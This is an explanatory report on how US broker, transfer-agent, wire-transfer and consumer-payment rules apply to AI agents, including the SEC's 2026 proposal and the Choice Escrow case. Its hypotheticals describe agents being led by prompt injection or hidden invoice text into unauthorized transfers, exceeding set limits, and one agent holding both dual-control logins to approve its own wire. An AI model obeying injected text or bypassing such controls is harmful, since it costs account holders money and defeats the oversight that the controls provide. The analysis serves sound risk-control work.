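### A customer's AI agent trades through a broker

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, including agents that run on Claude and ChatGPT. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in one dedicated account. The customer can require approval of each trade or let the agent trade without it. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these dedicated accounts by early July,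 according to The Information, though Robinhood has 27.7 million customers.

The stated-individual requirement does not apply here, because neither Robinhood nor its staff has discretion over the account. The customer authorizes the AI agent, and nobody at the broker has to approve its orders. Rule 3260 would apply if the broker ran the same software to choose shares for the customer. The treatment differs because a broker with discretion may profit from excessive trading with someone else's money, which the rule prohibits, whereas customers are free to make bad trades with their own.

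Nobody at the broker has to supervise the customer's AI agent, but the broker must still supervise its own business. Its pre-trade limits therefore apply, and a registered principal is responsible for reviewing the transactions. Robinhood's terms place all the risk of the agent's trades on the customer. They also warn that the agent's strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time, which is a problem for the broker's reviewers as well.

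The rules fit AI agents worst when it comes to order records. Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to record who phoned in an order for a customer, such as the customer's brother, but only to note that the entry was electronic if the customer entered the order that way. An AI agent is not a person the broker could identify, so its order most naturally counts as the customer's own electronic entry. The record can then be complete under the rule without showing that software chose the trade.

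Robinhood's arrangement provides better evidence than this minimum because the AI agent uses a known connection and a separate account. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instructions with what the AI agent did. If a customer told an AI agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it fell 2% in a day, and the agent bought $10,000, the comparison would show the discrepancy, but under Robinhood's terms the customer would still bear the loss.

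None of this evidence exists if the AI agent signs in to a broker's website with the customer's password. The agent then looks like an ordinary customer to the broker and can do anything the customer can, including sending money out. Its behavior may also resemble an account takeover, which FINRA reports has become notably more common over the past year. A broker can try to block all automated logins, as some banks do, but that also shuts out AI agents that customers authorized. A dedicated connection lets the broker admit authorized agents, confine each to one account, and cut it off without locking out the customer.

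## AI and the share register: transfer agent rules and the SEC's 2026 proposal

A company's register of shareholders is separate from brokers' records of what their customers own. Most US investors hold their shares through a broker, so the register lists a central depository's nominee in their place. Investors listed under their own names are called registered holders. The company usually hires a firm called a transfer agent to keep the register and record changes of ownership.

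The SEC wrote most of its transfer agent rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when clerks handled paper certificates. On September 1, 2026, it proposed a broad revision. The current rules set standards for speed, accuracy and records, but they rarely specify who must approve a transfer. The proposal would change that mainly for shares with legal restrictions on their sale.

### Why a wrong entry matters

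Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a company may treat the registered owner as the only person entitled to vote, receive notices and exercise an owner's other rights. If a transfer agent moves 500 shares to the wrong person, that person can vote them, collect the dividends and sell them until someone corrects the register. When a company registers a transfer on a forged instruction, it generally must give the true owner equivalent shares. An innocent buyer may be able to keep the originals, which can leave too many shares in circulation.

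The SEC's *Transfer Agent Rules* (2026), the release containing the proposal, describes three connected records that transfer agents keep. The master securityholder file lists each registered holder and what they own. The control book shows how many shares the company has authorized and issued. The transfer journal records changes in the order they happen. Many transfer agents also pay out dividends and interest, which came to nearly $4.4 trillion in 2024, excluding mutual funds.

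### A gift of 500 shares

Suppose a retired engineer is the registered holder of 2,000 shares in the pump manufacturer, worth $60 each, and wants to give 500 of them to a daughter. The engineer fills in a transfer form and takes it to a bank, where an employee checks the engineer's identity and stamps the form with a signature guarantee. The stamp does more than authenticate the signature, because it makes the bank liable if the signature is forged or the signer had no right to transfer the shares.

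An AI agent at the transfer agent could read the form, find the engineer's account and check that the stamp covers a transfer of $30,000. The Code entitles the company to reasonable assurance that the instruction is genuine, but it does not require a human to judge this. But the AI agent sees only a scan, and a forger can copy a stamp. A transfer agent should probably have the AI agent check the stamp against the guarantee program's records and refer the form to an employee if they don't match.

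Next, the AI agent must decide whether the transfer is routine. Rule 17Ad-2 requires transfer agents to complete at least 90% of each month's routine items within three business days. Non-routine items have no fixed deadline. They include transfers connected with a merger and transfers of shares someone else has claimed. If the engineer's former spouse has notified the transfer agent of a claim to the shares, the AI agent needs to find that notice and stop.

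Rule 17Ad-6 requires the transfer agent to keep the spouse's notice and the documents supporting any decision that an item was non-routine because of a merger or similar event. The proposal would extend the document requirement to all non-routine items. Neither the current rule nor the proposal requires a record of why an item was treated as routine. That makes sense if the concern is that a slow transfer agent will label items non-routine to escape the deadline. With an AI agent, wrongly treating an item as routine is more dangerous, because the spouse could lose the shares within seconds if the agent overlooks the claim. A careful transfer agent would log the reasons for both kinds of decision.

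Finally, the AI agent takes 500 shares off the engineer's entry in the master securityholder file and adds them to the daughter's. Rule 17Ad-10 requires posting to be accurate and prompt, generally within five business days. For shares without paper certificates, the posting is the transfer. With paper certificates, a clerk also had to cancel one certificate and issue another, which gave colleagues a chance to notice a problem. An AI agent with permission to post entries can complete the transfer alone, and the rule doesn't forbid this.

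Rule 17Ad-7 requires transfer agents to keep most processing records for two years, and the transfer journal for as long as they serve the company plus one year. If they store records electronically, they also need an audit system that accounts for every entry and change. Like the broker rules, the transfer agent rules do not mention prompts or model versions.

### Mistakes that leave the totals right

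The rules rely largely on comparing the transfer agent's records with each other to find errors. Currently, a "record difference" exists if the total in the master securityholder file does not equal the total in the control book, or if the details of shares presented for transfer do not match the file. The proposal would add a third test, whether the file is consistent with the transfer journal. The table applies the first and third tests, which compare internal records, to four mistakes an AI agent might make with the engineer's gift.

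| Mistake | Does the file's total match the control book? | Does the file match the journal? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5,000 shares instead of 500, but enters 500 in the journal | No | No |
| Takes the shares from another holder with the same name, but enters the engineer in the journal | Yes | No |
| Takes the shares from the other holder and enters that holder in the journal | Yes | Yes |
| Carries out a forged instruction | Yes | Yes |

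If one AI agent writes both records, the third mistake is more likely than the second, because the agent will probably enter the wrong name in both. Someone would have to compare the entry with the original form to find the error. The forgery might be discovered only after a call to the engineer.

The first mistake is easy to detect but can be expensive. If the daughter has already sold the extra 4,500 shares, Rule 17Ad-10 generally gives the transfer agent 60 days from discovering the error to recover them or buy the same number. Buying them would cost $270,000 at $60 a share. The transfer agent can get another 30 days if the holder confirms in writing that the shares will come back, and it doesn't have to buy any if a surety bond covers the loss. The rule applies whether a clerk or an AI agent made the mistake. Conventional software can prevent the mistake with a hard limit that blocks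 any ordinary transfer in which the number of shares credited differs from the number debited.

Rule 17Ad-10 also has the clearest authorization requirement in the current rules. A transfer agent may not change the control book without written authorization from a "duly authorized agent of the issuer". An AI agent at the transfer agent could enter the change but not authorize it. An AI agent at the issuer probably couldn't authorize it either, since software is not an agent in law.

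Fraudsters have exploited weak checks on companies' instructions and shareholders' identities. In 2022, someone hijacked an email exchange between a company and its transfer agent, now called Equiniti Trust Company, and posed as an employee of the company. The transfer agent followed instructions to issue new shares, sell them and send the money abroad. In 2023, thieves used stolen Social Security numbers to open fake accounts at the same firm. Its system linked these to real accounts because the numbers matched, even though the names did not. According to the SEC, clients' combined losses from the two incidents were about $4.08 million after recoveries.

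An AI agent that read the first fraudster's emails might have believed them too. It might have done better in the second case, where an automatic process ignored a mismatch that almost any reader would have noticed.

### Vaults, fingerprints and outside accountants

Rule 17Ad-12 requires transfer agents to keep securities reasonably free from the risk of theft, loss or destruction, and to protect the money they hold against misuse. The level of protection required depends on the circumstances, including its cost and how much money is at risk. When the SEC proposed the rule in 1982, its examples of safeguards included security guards, locked doors, passwords and "dual control vaults", which one person cannot open alone.

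The vault is a form of separation of duties, but it is only an example of a safeguard that a transfer agent might choose. In a modern equivalent, the AI agent would prepare a large transfer and an employee would release it. The case for this is stronger if the AI agent can also change the bank details for dividends, because one forged email could then redirect both the shares and the income from them.

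The fingerprinting requirement is harder to apply to AI agents. The Securities Exchange Act requires transfer agents, like brokers, to fingerprint their directors, officers and employees and to send the prints to the Attorney General for a background check. Rule 17f-2 exempts people who don't sell securities, don't regularly handle securities, money or the original records, and don't directly supervise anyone who does. A clerk who posts transfers therefore has to give fingerprints.

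An AI agent is not an employee and has no fingerprints, so a transfer agent that replaces a clerk with an AI agent does not break the fingerprinting rule, but it loses the background check. The person who most needs checking is then whoever can rewrite the AI agent's instructions. The rule does not clearly cover an employee whose only access to the register is through the AI agent, and it generally does not cover engineers at an outside AI supplier. A cautious transfer agent would fingerprint such an employee anyway and prevent the supplier's engineers from changing the instructions.

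A fingerprint background check finds only people who already have a record. In a case the SEC settled in 2017, a records manager at Columbia Management's transfer agent looked up the personal details of foreign shareholders who had died, then stole their money and securities. An AI agent that could search the whole register could help such a manager find suitable accounts much faster. Logs of each user's requests to the agent would help more than fingerprinting against this kind of theft, if someone other than the manager reads them.

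Rule 17Ad-13 also requires certain transfer agents to file an independent accountant's report every year, as the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) explains. The report covers the internal controls over transfers of ownership and the safeguarding of the related securities and money. An accountant would ask much the same questions about an AI agent here as in an accounts department, especially about its access rights and changes to its model.

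Some transfer agents never face those questions. The rule exempts firms that serve only their own corporate group, banks whose boards receive a similar report, and most small transfer agents. Small agents are those that received fewer than 500 items for transfer and fewer than 500 for processing in six months, or about four of each per business day. A firm this small could easily give all its work to one AI agent, with no outside accountant to examine the result.

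### What the SEC proposed in September 2026

Peirce recalls in *SEC Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Transfer Agent Rules* that two SEC commissioners called for an urgent update to the rules in 2015. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Modernization of Transfer Agent Rules* (2026), describes the existing requirements as "largely adopted decades ago for a paper-certificate market".

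The SEC cites AI as one reason for the revision. It says transfer agents that adopt AI need proper controls, accurate descriptions of what their systems can do, and "effective oversight of automated processes". These statements are in the introduction, but the proposed rules on records, posting, risk and compliance do not mention AI. The SEC also calls its present rules "silent" on cybersecurity and operational risk. Transfer agents still can't ignore these risks, since the SEC penalized Equiniti under the present Rule 17Ad-12.

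That rule would change the most. Transfer agents now have a general duty to protect securities and money. Under the proposal, they would need written policies "reasonably designed" to protect those assets against theft, misuse and unauthorized access. The policies would also have to identify, measure, monitor and mitigate any material risk from the firm's operations. An AI agent that posts transfers would almost certainly create such a risk. Each transfer agent would also need a continuity plan and would have to test it at least once a year. If the firm uses an AI agent, the plan should cover what happens if the supplier's service fails or a model is withdrawn.

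The SEC estimates that the paperwork for this rule would take each transfer agent an average of 30 hours, 24 of them at the start. That might be enough time to write a policy on AI agents, but hardly enough to measure how often they make mistakes.

Other changes would make the rules stricter about time. Transfer agents would need policies designed to complete all routine transfers within one business day. For a transfer agent with 2,000 routine items a month, the thresholds would change as follows:

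| Consequence | Present rule (late after three business days) | Proposed rule (late after one business day) |
|---|---|---|
| Must report to the SEC | More than 200 late in a month | More than 60 late in a month |
| May not take on new business | More than 500 late in each of two consecutive months | More than 100 late in each of two consecutive months |

The rules set no comparable limit on wrong transfers, so a transfer agent worried about these thresholds has a reason to prefer a fast AI agent to a careful reviewer. But the deadline does not rule out human review. Reviewing 2,000 items at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one employee. The deadline is more likely to be hard to meet on busy days or when that employee is away. The SEC believes that the vast majority of transfer agents already finish routine items within a day.

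The proposal would also rescind Rule 17Ad-4, which exempts small transfer agents and some kinds of securities from the deadlines and related recordkeeping requirements, and would end small firms' exemption from the accountant's report. The SEC reasons that automated systems are now available to even the smallest firms. If some of them buy AI agents to meet the new deadline, an outside accountant would at least examine their controls each year.

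### Who would have to approve a transfer

Rules 17Ad-6, 17Ad-7, 17Ad-10, 17Ad-12 and 17Ad-30 contain most of the proposal's requirements for transfer agents' daily work. None would explicitly require separation of duties or human approval of an ordinary transfer. A new rule, 17Ad-31, would go further for restricted shares.

| Rule, as proposed | Main requirement | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
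| 17Ad-6 | Keep all three main records, and records of rejected items | Nobody |
| 17Ad-7 | Keep most records for six years, with an audit trail | Nobody |
| 17Ad-10 | Post transfers within one business day | The company, for changes to the control book, as now |
| 17Ad-12 | Manage risks under written policies | Nobody |
| 17Ad-30 | Follow written compliance policies | The board, for the policies |
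| 17Ad-31 | Prevent illegal sales of restricted shares | Company employees and, in some cases, the transfer agent's management |

In connection with Rule 17Ad-12, the SEC uses "segregation" to mean keeping clients' money in a separate bank account, not separating duties. An examiner could still decide that a transfer agent's policies were not reasonably designed if one AI agent could accept an instruction, post the transfer and change the holder's contact details. That conclusion would be sensible, but the text does not guarantee it. In the release, the SEC asks the public dozens of questions about these five rules, including whether Rule 17Ad-12 should set more specific minimum standards, but not whether a person should approve what an automated system does.

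The audit trail in Rule 17Ad-7 would help after a mistake because it would have to show who viewed, changed or deleted a record and when, including failed attempts. But the rule requires "the identity of the user", which could be an AI agent's own login, so a complete log might not name the employee who instructed the agent. The SEC considers a longer retention period of six years essential, partly because transfer agents are using more AI. That period would apply only to records that some rule already requires, and those still would not expressly include prompts or model versions.

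Under Rule 17Ad-30, a transfer agent's board would have to approve the compliance policies at least once a year, or after a material change in operations. Using an AI agent to replace the clerks who post transfers would surely count as a material change. It is less clear whether a new version of the model would, and the SEC asks whether it should give guidance on what "material" means.

Rule 17Ad-31 comes closest to requiring human approval. Shares that a company sells privately usually carry a restrictive legend, a notice that the holder may not freely resell them. Removing the legend too early can help someone illegally sell unregistered shares to the public. The transfer agent would need a current list of "issuer employees" who may give instructions about legends, and could not act on such instructions from anyone else. A company's AI agent is not an employee, so it could not be listed.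 It could draft the request, but a listed employee would have to send it.

The transfer agent would also need a reasonable basis to believe that the transaction was legal. It could obtain and review an opinion from an independent lawyer, or make its own written analysis. An AI agent could prepare that analysis, but the transfer agent's management would still have to review and approve it.

The rule requires no such approval when there is a lawyer's opinion, so an AI agent could conceivably review the opinion and remove the legend by itself. The transfer agent can use this method only if it is "not aware" of signs that the sale may be illegal. The SEC lists several such signs, including similar documents from different companies that involve the same lawyer. An AI agent that reads every file might be better than a clerk at spotting this. If the AI had read all the documents and failed to flag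 the similarities, the transfer agent would struggle to argue that it was unaware.

The SEC's two-page summary, *Proposed Transfer Agent Rule Modernization* (2026), lists a public comment period of 60 days from publication. Publication was scheduled for September 4, so the period ended in early November. The current rules apply until the SEC adopts new ones.

### Transfers that no one approves

On a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly, a transfer can already happen without anyone at the transfer agent approving it. Suppose the pump manufacturer issues its shares as tokens, digital units that each represent one share. The transfer agent first approves the wallets (blockchain accounts) that may hold them. When the engineer sends 500 tokens to the daughter, a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) checks that both wallets are approved and moves the tokens.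 If the blockchain serves as the register, the daughter now owns the shares.

In effect, the transfer agent has authorized in advance any transfer that meets the contract's conditions. But the contract accepts any instruction signed with the wallet's private key (a secret code), and no bank guarantees that the engineer wanted the transfer. If the engineer's AI agent holds the key and a prompt injection tricks it into signing a transfer to an attacker's wallet, the contract will move the shares as long as that wallet is approved.

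Under the proposal, only shareholders and "their authorized agents" could request a transfer. This would not help the engineer much, because the AI agent's instruction would most naturally count as the engineer's own.

Under its 2026 proposal, the SEC would let transfer agents use a blockchain as the master securityholder file, provided that they keep "exclusive control" of it at all times. It is unclear whether a transfer agent has exclusive control when a contract lets shareholders change the register themselves. The transfer agent could argue that it does, because it approves the wallets and can block transfers. On a stricter reading, control is not exclusive if a shareholder can change an entry without the transfer agent's involvement. The SEC asks how it should treat records that exist only on a blockchain the transfer agent does not exclusively control, so it has not settled the matter.

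The other rules would still apply if a smart contract were used. The proposed definition of a transfer request includes instructions to any electronic system that the transfer agent has "controlled, operated, or enabled", so the deadlines and recordkeeping requirements would apply. *Recordkeeping in the Blockchain Era* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, interprets the new Rule 17Ad-12 as covering the operational risks of smart contracts. Rule 17Ad-31 would also apply to unregistered transfers by the company's officers and directors, so the contract would have to block their wallets until the transfer agent had a reasonable basis to let the transfer proceed.

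Correcting a mistake is harder on a blockchain that does not allow deletions. The transfer agent has to add a new entry that returns the shares, possibly without the cooperation of the person who received them, so the smart contract must give someone the power to move tokens out of any holder's wallet. An AI agent with that power could reassign the whole register. A transfer agent can enforce four-eyes approval by setting the contract to block these transfers unless two employees sign, but the SEC's proposal would not specifically require this.

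## An AI agent that sends a company's wires: bank security procedures and dual control

A shareholder who loses shares to a forger can generally demand equivalent shares from the company that issued them, but a company that loses money to a forger often has a weaker claim against its bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted with few changes, decides who bears the loss on a business wire. (Consumers' electronic payments mostly fall under separate federal rules that protect the payer better.) The bank bears the loss by default, but it can shift the loss to the customer by showing that it checked the order in a reasonable way. An AI agent that uses the company's own credentials will pass most such checks.

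### When a wire binds the company

Article 4A calls a customer's instruction to its bank a payment order. Under section 4A-202, as printed in the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order binds the customer if the customer authorized it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". Banks can seldom prove either, because they see only an electronic message.

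The section therefore also lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, which is a method for checking that an order comes from the customer. An order that passes the check binds the customer "whether or not authorized", as long as the procedure is commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any written limits the customer had placed on its orders.

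A security procedure can be "commercially reasonable" without being the best available. A court considers what the customer wanted, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. If the customer turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by payment orders accepted under a weaker one, the weaker one is treated as commercially reasonable.

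Under an exception in Section 4A-203 for some fraud, the customer gets its money back if it proves that the order was not caused, "directly or indirectly", by anyone it had ever entrusted with payment duties, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. It must also rule out anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained helpful information from a source it controlled. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, in effect since June 3, 2026, adds that it does not matter whether the customer was at fault. A company could use the exception if thieves broke into the bank's computers, but not if they took a password from the computer of one of the company's clerks.

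Section 4A-205 covers payment orders that mistakenly go to the wrong recipient, exceed the intended amount or duplicate an earlier order, according to the Iowa Legislature's *Erroneous payment orders*. The customer is protected only if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting errors, it followed that procedure, and the bank would have caught the error by following it too. A password check doesn't qualify because it verifies the sender's identity without checking the order for errors.

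### Choice Escrow and the $440,000 wire

In March 2010, thieves sent $440,000 of buyers' money to Cyprus from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held the money until property sales closed. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Judge Wollman (2014) explained for the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court why the company, not its bank, had to bear the loss.

BancorpSouth gave each online user a password and used software to check that the user was on a familiar computer. Customers could also set a daily limit on wires and use dual control, under which one user's order waited in a queue until a second user logged in and approved it. Choice turned down both options and signed a waiver for dual control, so two of its employees could each send wires alone.

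In November 2009 a Choice director forwarded the bank a warning about stolen passwords and asked whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires, and again recommended dual control. The director refused because one employee was often alone in the office, which would make dual control hard "unless we all shared pass words".

A virus later infected an employee's computer. It gave a thief the employee's password and let the thief imitate the computer, so the thief's order for $440,000 passed both remaining checks.

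The court accepted that checking for a password and a familiar computer may no longer have been enough by 2010. But the bank had responded by offering dual control. A thief would also have needed a second employee's credentials, and an unexplained order waiting for approval would have alerted the company. Inconvenience was a poor excuse for not using it, because the second employee could have approved a wire hours after the first one entered it, and the employee who was often alone wasn't authorized to send wires.

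Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure needs a human to check every order for anything unusual. The court rejected this because Article 4A doesn't mention such a review and the bank had about 400,000 checking customers. The memo on the fraudulent wire read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled property sales, but the court did not expect bank staff to remember each customer's line of business. The court also found that the bank had not disobeyed an instruction, since the director's email about foreign wires only asked a question. Choice lost its $440,000, and the court revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

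Banks sometimes lose these cases. In *Patco* (2012), the First Circuit found a Maine bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. The bank's software had rated the fraudulent transfers as very risky, but nobody acted on the ratings. In *Experi-Metal*, a 2011 Michigan case, the bank lost after it allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually had a zero balance.

The court praised dual control because it reasoned that two employees of the same company were unlikely to fall for the same scam. That is much less certain if both users are AI agents, because models often make the same mistakes.

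### Who loses when an AI agent sends $480,000

Suppose the pump manufacturer has a treasury AI agent that pays suppliers by wire, with a limit of $50,000. A forged invoice for $480,000 arrives in the pump supplier's name, with a fraudster's account number and hidden text claiming that the finance director has approved an exception to the limit. The AI agent logs in with its own credentials and sends the wire, and by evening the fraudster has moved the money abroad.

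If the limit appeared only in the AI agent's instructions, the bank had no way of knowing about it, and the company will almost certainly bear the loss. If the AI agent is an instrument, the company sent the order itself, so the order is authorized and the exception in section 4A-203, which covers only unauthorized orders, doesn't apply. If a court instead treated the AI agent like an employee who had exceeded a limit, the order might be unauthorized, but it would still bind the company because it passed the security procedure.

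In that second situation, section 4A-203 probably would not help the company. The company could argue that the forger never worked for it and never had a password, and that the AI agent is not a "person" whom anyone could entrust with duties. But an employee with payment duties gave the AI agent its login, so that employee arguably caused the order indirectly. A forger who can steer the AI agent with hidden text has also, in a sense, gained access to the company's payment systems.

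Section 4A-205 would help the company only if the bank had agreed to a check for errors, such as holding any wire to a new account until the company confirmed it, and then skipped the check. The supplier's name on the order gives the company little protection, because section 4A-207 generally lets the bank that receives the wire rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people.

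*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, reaches a similar result, treating it as largely settled that customers are responsible for any payments a third party, "human or AI", makes with login details they gave it. The exceptions are when the customer had told the bank that the third party no longer had permission, or when the bank broke its own security procedure.

If the company had instead set the limit at the bank, the bank's software would have rejected the wire, as BancorpSouth's would have rejected any wire over a daily limit. If the software failed and the wire went out, the bank would have trouble passing the loss on to the company. According to the official commentary on Article 4A, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, the bank has to prove that it complied with any restriction the customer placed on its orders. The bank could still argue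 that the wire was authorized through the company's own software, but the company had told the bank in writing to refuse payments of that size.

As with trading limits, a daily cap is safer than a per-wire cap, because the AI agent could evade a per-wire cap by splitting the payment. The agent's login should also lack the administrator rights needed to raise the cap.

Suppose the company had agreed to dual control, but found the second approval slow and gave the AI agent both logins. The agent enters the wire as the maker, logs in again as the approver, and releases it. The bank sees two valid users and has done everything it promised. The company is in much the same position as Choice would have been if "we all shared pass words". It goes through both steps of dual control without getting the protection, and it can't complain that the bank failed to offer a better procedure.

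Newer versions of section 4A-202 make this even clearer. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* requires compliance with "the bank's" obligations under the procedure, so a customer's failure to keep its logins separate doesn't count against the bank. The company's best remaining argument would be that the bank acted in bad faith, since both logins came from the same server two seconds apart and the bank must have known that one program held both. The Eighth Circuit left little room for this argument when it held that the good-faith inquiry is narrow if a procedure runs automatically. The argument would be stronger if someone at the bank had been told about the arrangement.

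| Control | What happens to the $480,000 order | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only in the AI agent's instructions | The bank sends it | The company |
| $50,000 daily limit at the bank | The bank rejects it | Nobody |
| The same limit, but the bank fails to apply it | The bank sends it | The bank |
| Dual control, with both logins held by the AI agent | The bank sends it | The company |
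| Dual control, with a human approver | It waits for the human | Nobody, or the company if the human approves it |

The company is better off in the last row than in the first only if the approver checks the account number against its own records.

An outside provider may run the AI agent and transmit its orders to the bank. Section 4A-206, in Trellis' *Transmission of payment order through funds transfer or other communication system*, treats a third-party system that transmits an order to the bank as the sender's agent. If the company asks for $48,000 and the system transmits $480,000, the order is for $480,000. The drafters had in mind systems that relay messages, so it is unclear whether the section covers a service that also decides what to pay. If it does, the company would have to recover the money from the provider. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, how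 the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist. The company's contract with the provider may well matter more than the statute.

### Limits in payment products

A company that wants limits that don't depend on the AI agent itself needs a bank or payment service that enforces them. In 2025, Mercury, a US company that offers business bank accounts, let customers choose between several kinds of digital key for their software. One could only read account data. Another could send money and manage recipients without further approval, but worked only from internet addresses the customer had listed. A third could be restricted to requesting payments, which an administrator then had to approve.

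An AI agent with the third kind of key can be the maker but not the checker, even if it is fooled by a forged invoice. The second kind lets the agent both add a recipient and pay them, two powers that an auditor would want separated. The list of internet addresses helps against a thief who steals the key, but not against a forged invoice, since the order still comes from the company's own server. The list also has limited legal weight, because under 2022 amendments to Article 4A, which many states have adopted, requiring orders to come from a known internet address is not a security procedure by itself.

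Lawyers who advise the makers of such products recommend similar controls. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* suggests measures against "overpaying a vendor due to misread invoice data", logs of what the AI agent did, and human review of large or risky payments. Goodwin recommends that the product pause for confirmation when the recipient or the amount is unusual. The $480,000 wire would have triggered either firm's checkpoint. But a checkpoint inside the product is effective only to the extent that it is separate from the AI agent, and it does not bind the bank unless the bank and the company have agreed to it.

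### Authentication guidance and Nacha's fraud rules

In *Choice Escrow*, both sides accepted 2005 guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, as the standard for reasonable security. The guidance recommends combining at least two of three factors: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a card; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint.

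In 2021 the council replaced that guidance with a version that also covers software connecting to a bank without a person logging in. The council considers a single authentication factor inadequate for high-risk users and transactions. The guidance is not binding, but a bank that ignored it would find it harder to argue that its security procedure is commercially reasonable.

An AI agent has no fingerprint, and its password and digital key may be stored on the same server. Anyone who takes over that server gets both factors at once, much as the virus did at Choice. Storing the key in separate hardware would reduce this risk. More factors would not have stopped the $480,000 wire, though, because the AI agent was the authorized user.

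Nacha's rules address the problem more directly, but they don't apply to wires. They govern the ACH network, which carries payroll, supplier payments and other bank transfers in batches. Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules took effect in two stages in 2026, in March for banks that send payments and the largest businesses, and in June for the rest. Businesses that send ACH payments now need risk-based procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that are unauthorized or obtained under "false pretenses", which include lying about who owns the receiving account. Businesses must review these procedures at least once a year.

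If the manufacturer's AI agent had paid the forged invoice by ACH, Nacha's rules would therefore have covered the payment, even though the company's own software approved it. Both the manufacturer and its bank have a duty to monitor for fraud. The manufacturer doesn't have to screen every payment beforehand, but it can't decide that it needs no monitoring. The rules don't require a person to do the monitoring, so a company could give the job to an AI agent, though it would be unwise to use the one that makes the payments. They also leave Article 4A's division of losses unchanged, so a company that monitors badly risks trouble with its bank and with Nacha in addition to losing the money.

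### Whether model-risk guidance covers AI agents

Banks also have guidance on managing the risks of their own models, meaning the statistical methods they use to score loans or detect fraud. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on April 17, 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple rule-based software, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores wires for fraud, but not an AI agent that investigates the same wires or a program that blocks any wire over $50,000.

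The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out AI agents, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the agents remain subject to the general expectations for risk management at banks. The agencies also said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners that covers payments. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The OCC (2026) advises judging a system by the harm it could do rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore deserve stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. On that view, the treasury AI agent's permission to send wires matters more than which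 model it runs on.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The framework describes human approval before an action, and human monitoring with the power to intervene, as options that a bank may match to the risk. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already raising AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners.

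Most of this concerns AI that banks use themselves, and no bank examiner will inspect the manufacturer's treasury AI agent. The OCC's framework touches on customers' software in one place, where it suggests that a bank's plans for handling failures may address outside AI agents that use its channels. A bank that followed this suggestion might give AI agents their own type of login, with a low daily limit by default and no power to approve payments. If the bank offered the manufacturer this login and the manufacturer declined in writing, *Choice Escrow* suggests that the bank would have a strong defense against a claim for the missing $480,000.

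## An AI agent in a US consumer's bank account: Regulation E and the banks' new terms

When a thief steals a consumer's bank password and empties the account, US federal law usually makes the bank refund everything except the first $50, a protection the pump manufacturer doesn't have for its wire transfers. But consumers lose most of that protection if the money was sent by someone they had given access to the account, and an AI agent may count as such a person. In autumn 2026, several of the largest US banks barred outside AI agents or changed their terms to make customers bear the losses. Whether those terms are enforceable depends on how the loss happened.

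### Unauthorized transfers under Regulation E

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E, which covers debit card payments, direct debits and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, though generally not wires.

The main protection applies only to unauthorized transfers. Under the definition reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes any transfer by a person "who was furnished the access device" by the consumer. The CFPB says an access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers, so a bank password is one.

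Suppose a consumer lends a roommate a debit card and PIN to withdraw $40, and the roommate takes $400. The bank has no way of knowing about the $40 limit. The roommate had no authority to take the other $360, but the consumer bears the whole loss because the consumer furnished the card.

The exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. Telling the other person is not enough. If a consumer deletes an AI app on Monday, the AI agent may keep running on its provider's servers and pay a $300 bill on Tuesday. The consumer bears that payment. If the consumer phones the bank on Wednesday to withdraw authorization and the agent pays another $300 on Thursday, the bank bears the second payment.

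An AI agent fits this definition awkwardly, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. If the agent is a tool, the consumer initiated the payment, so it cannot be unauthorized. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the consumer furnished that company with the password, and the exclusion applies. Either way, the consumer bears the loss, at least when no outsider has interfered. Goodwin concludes that the consumer is responsible even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Colliander (2026), writing in Swedish in *Bankerna*, reports that no regulator or court has ruled on the point.

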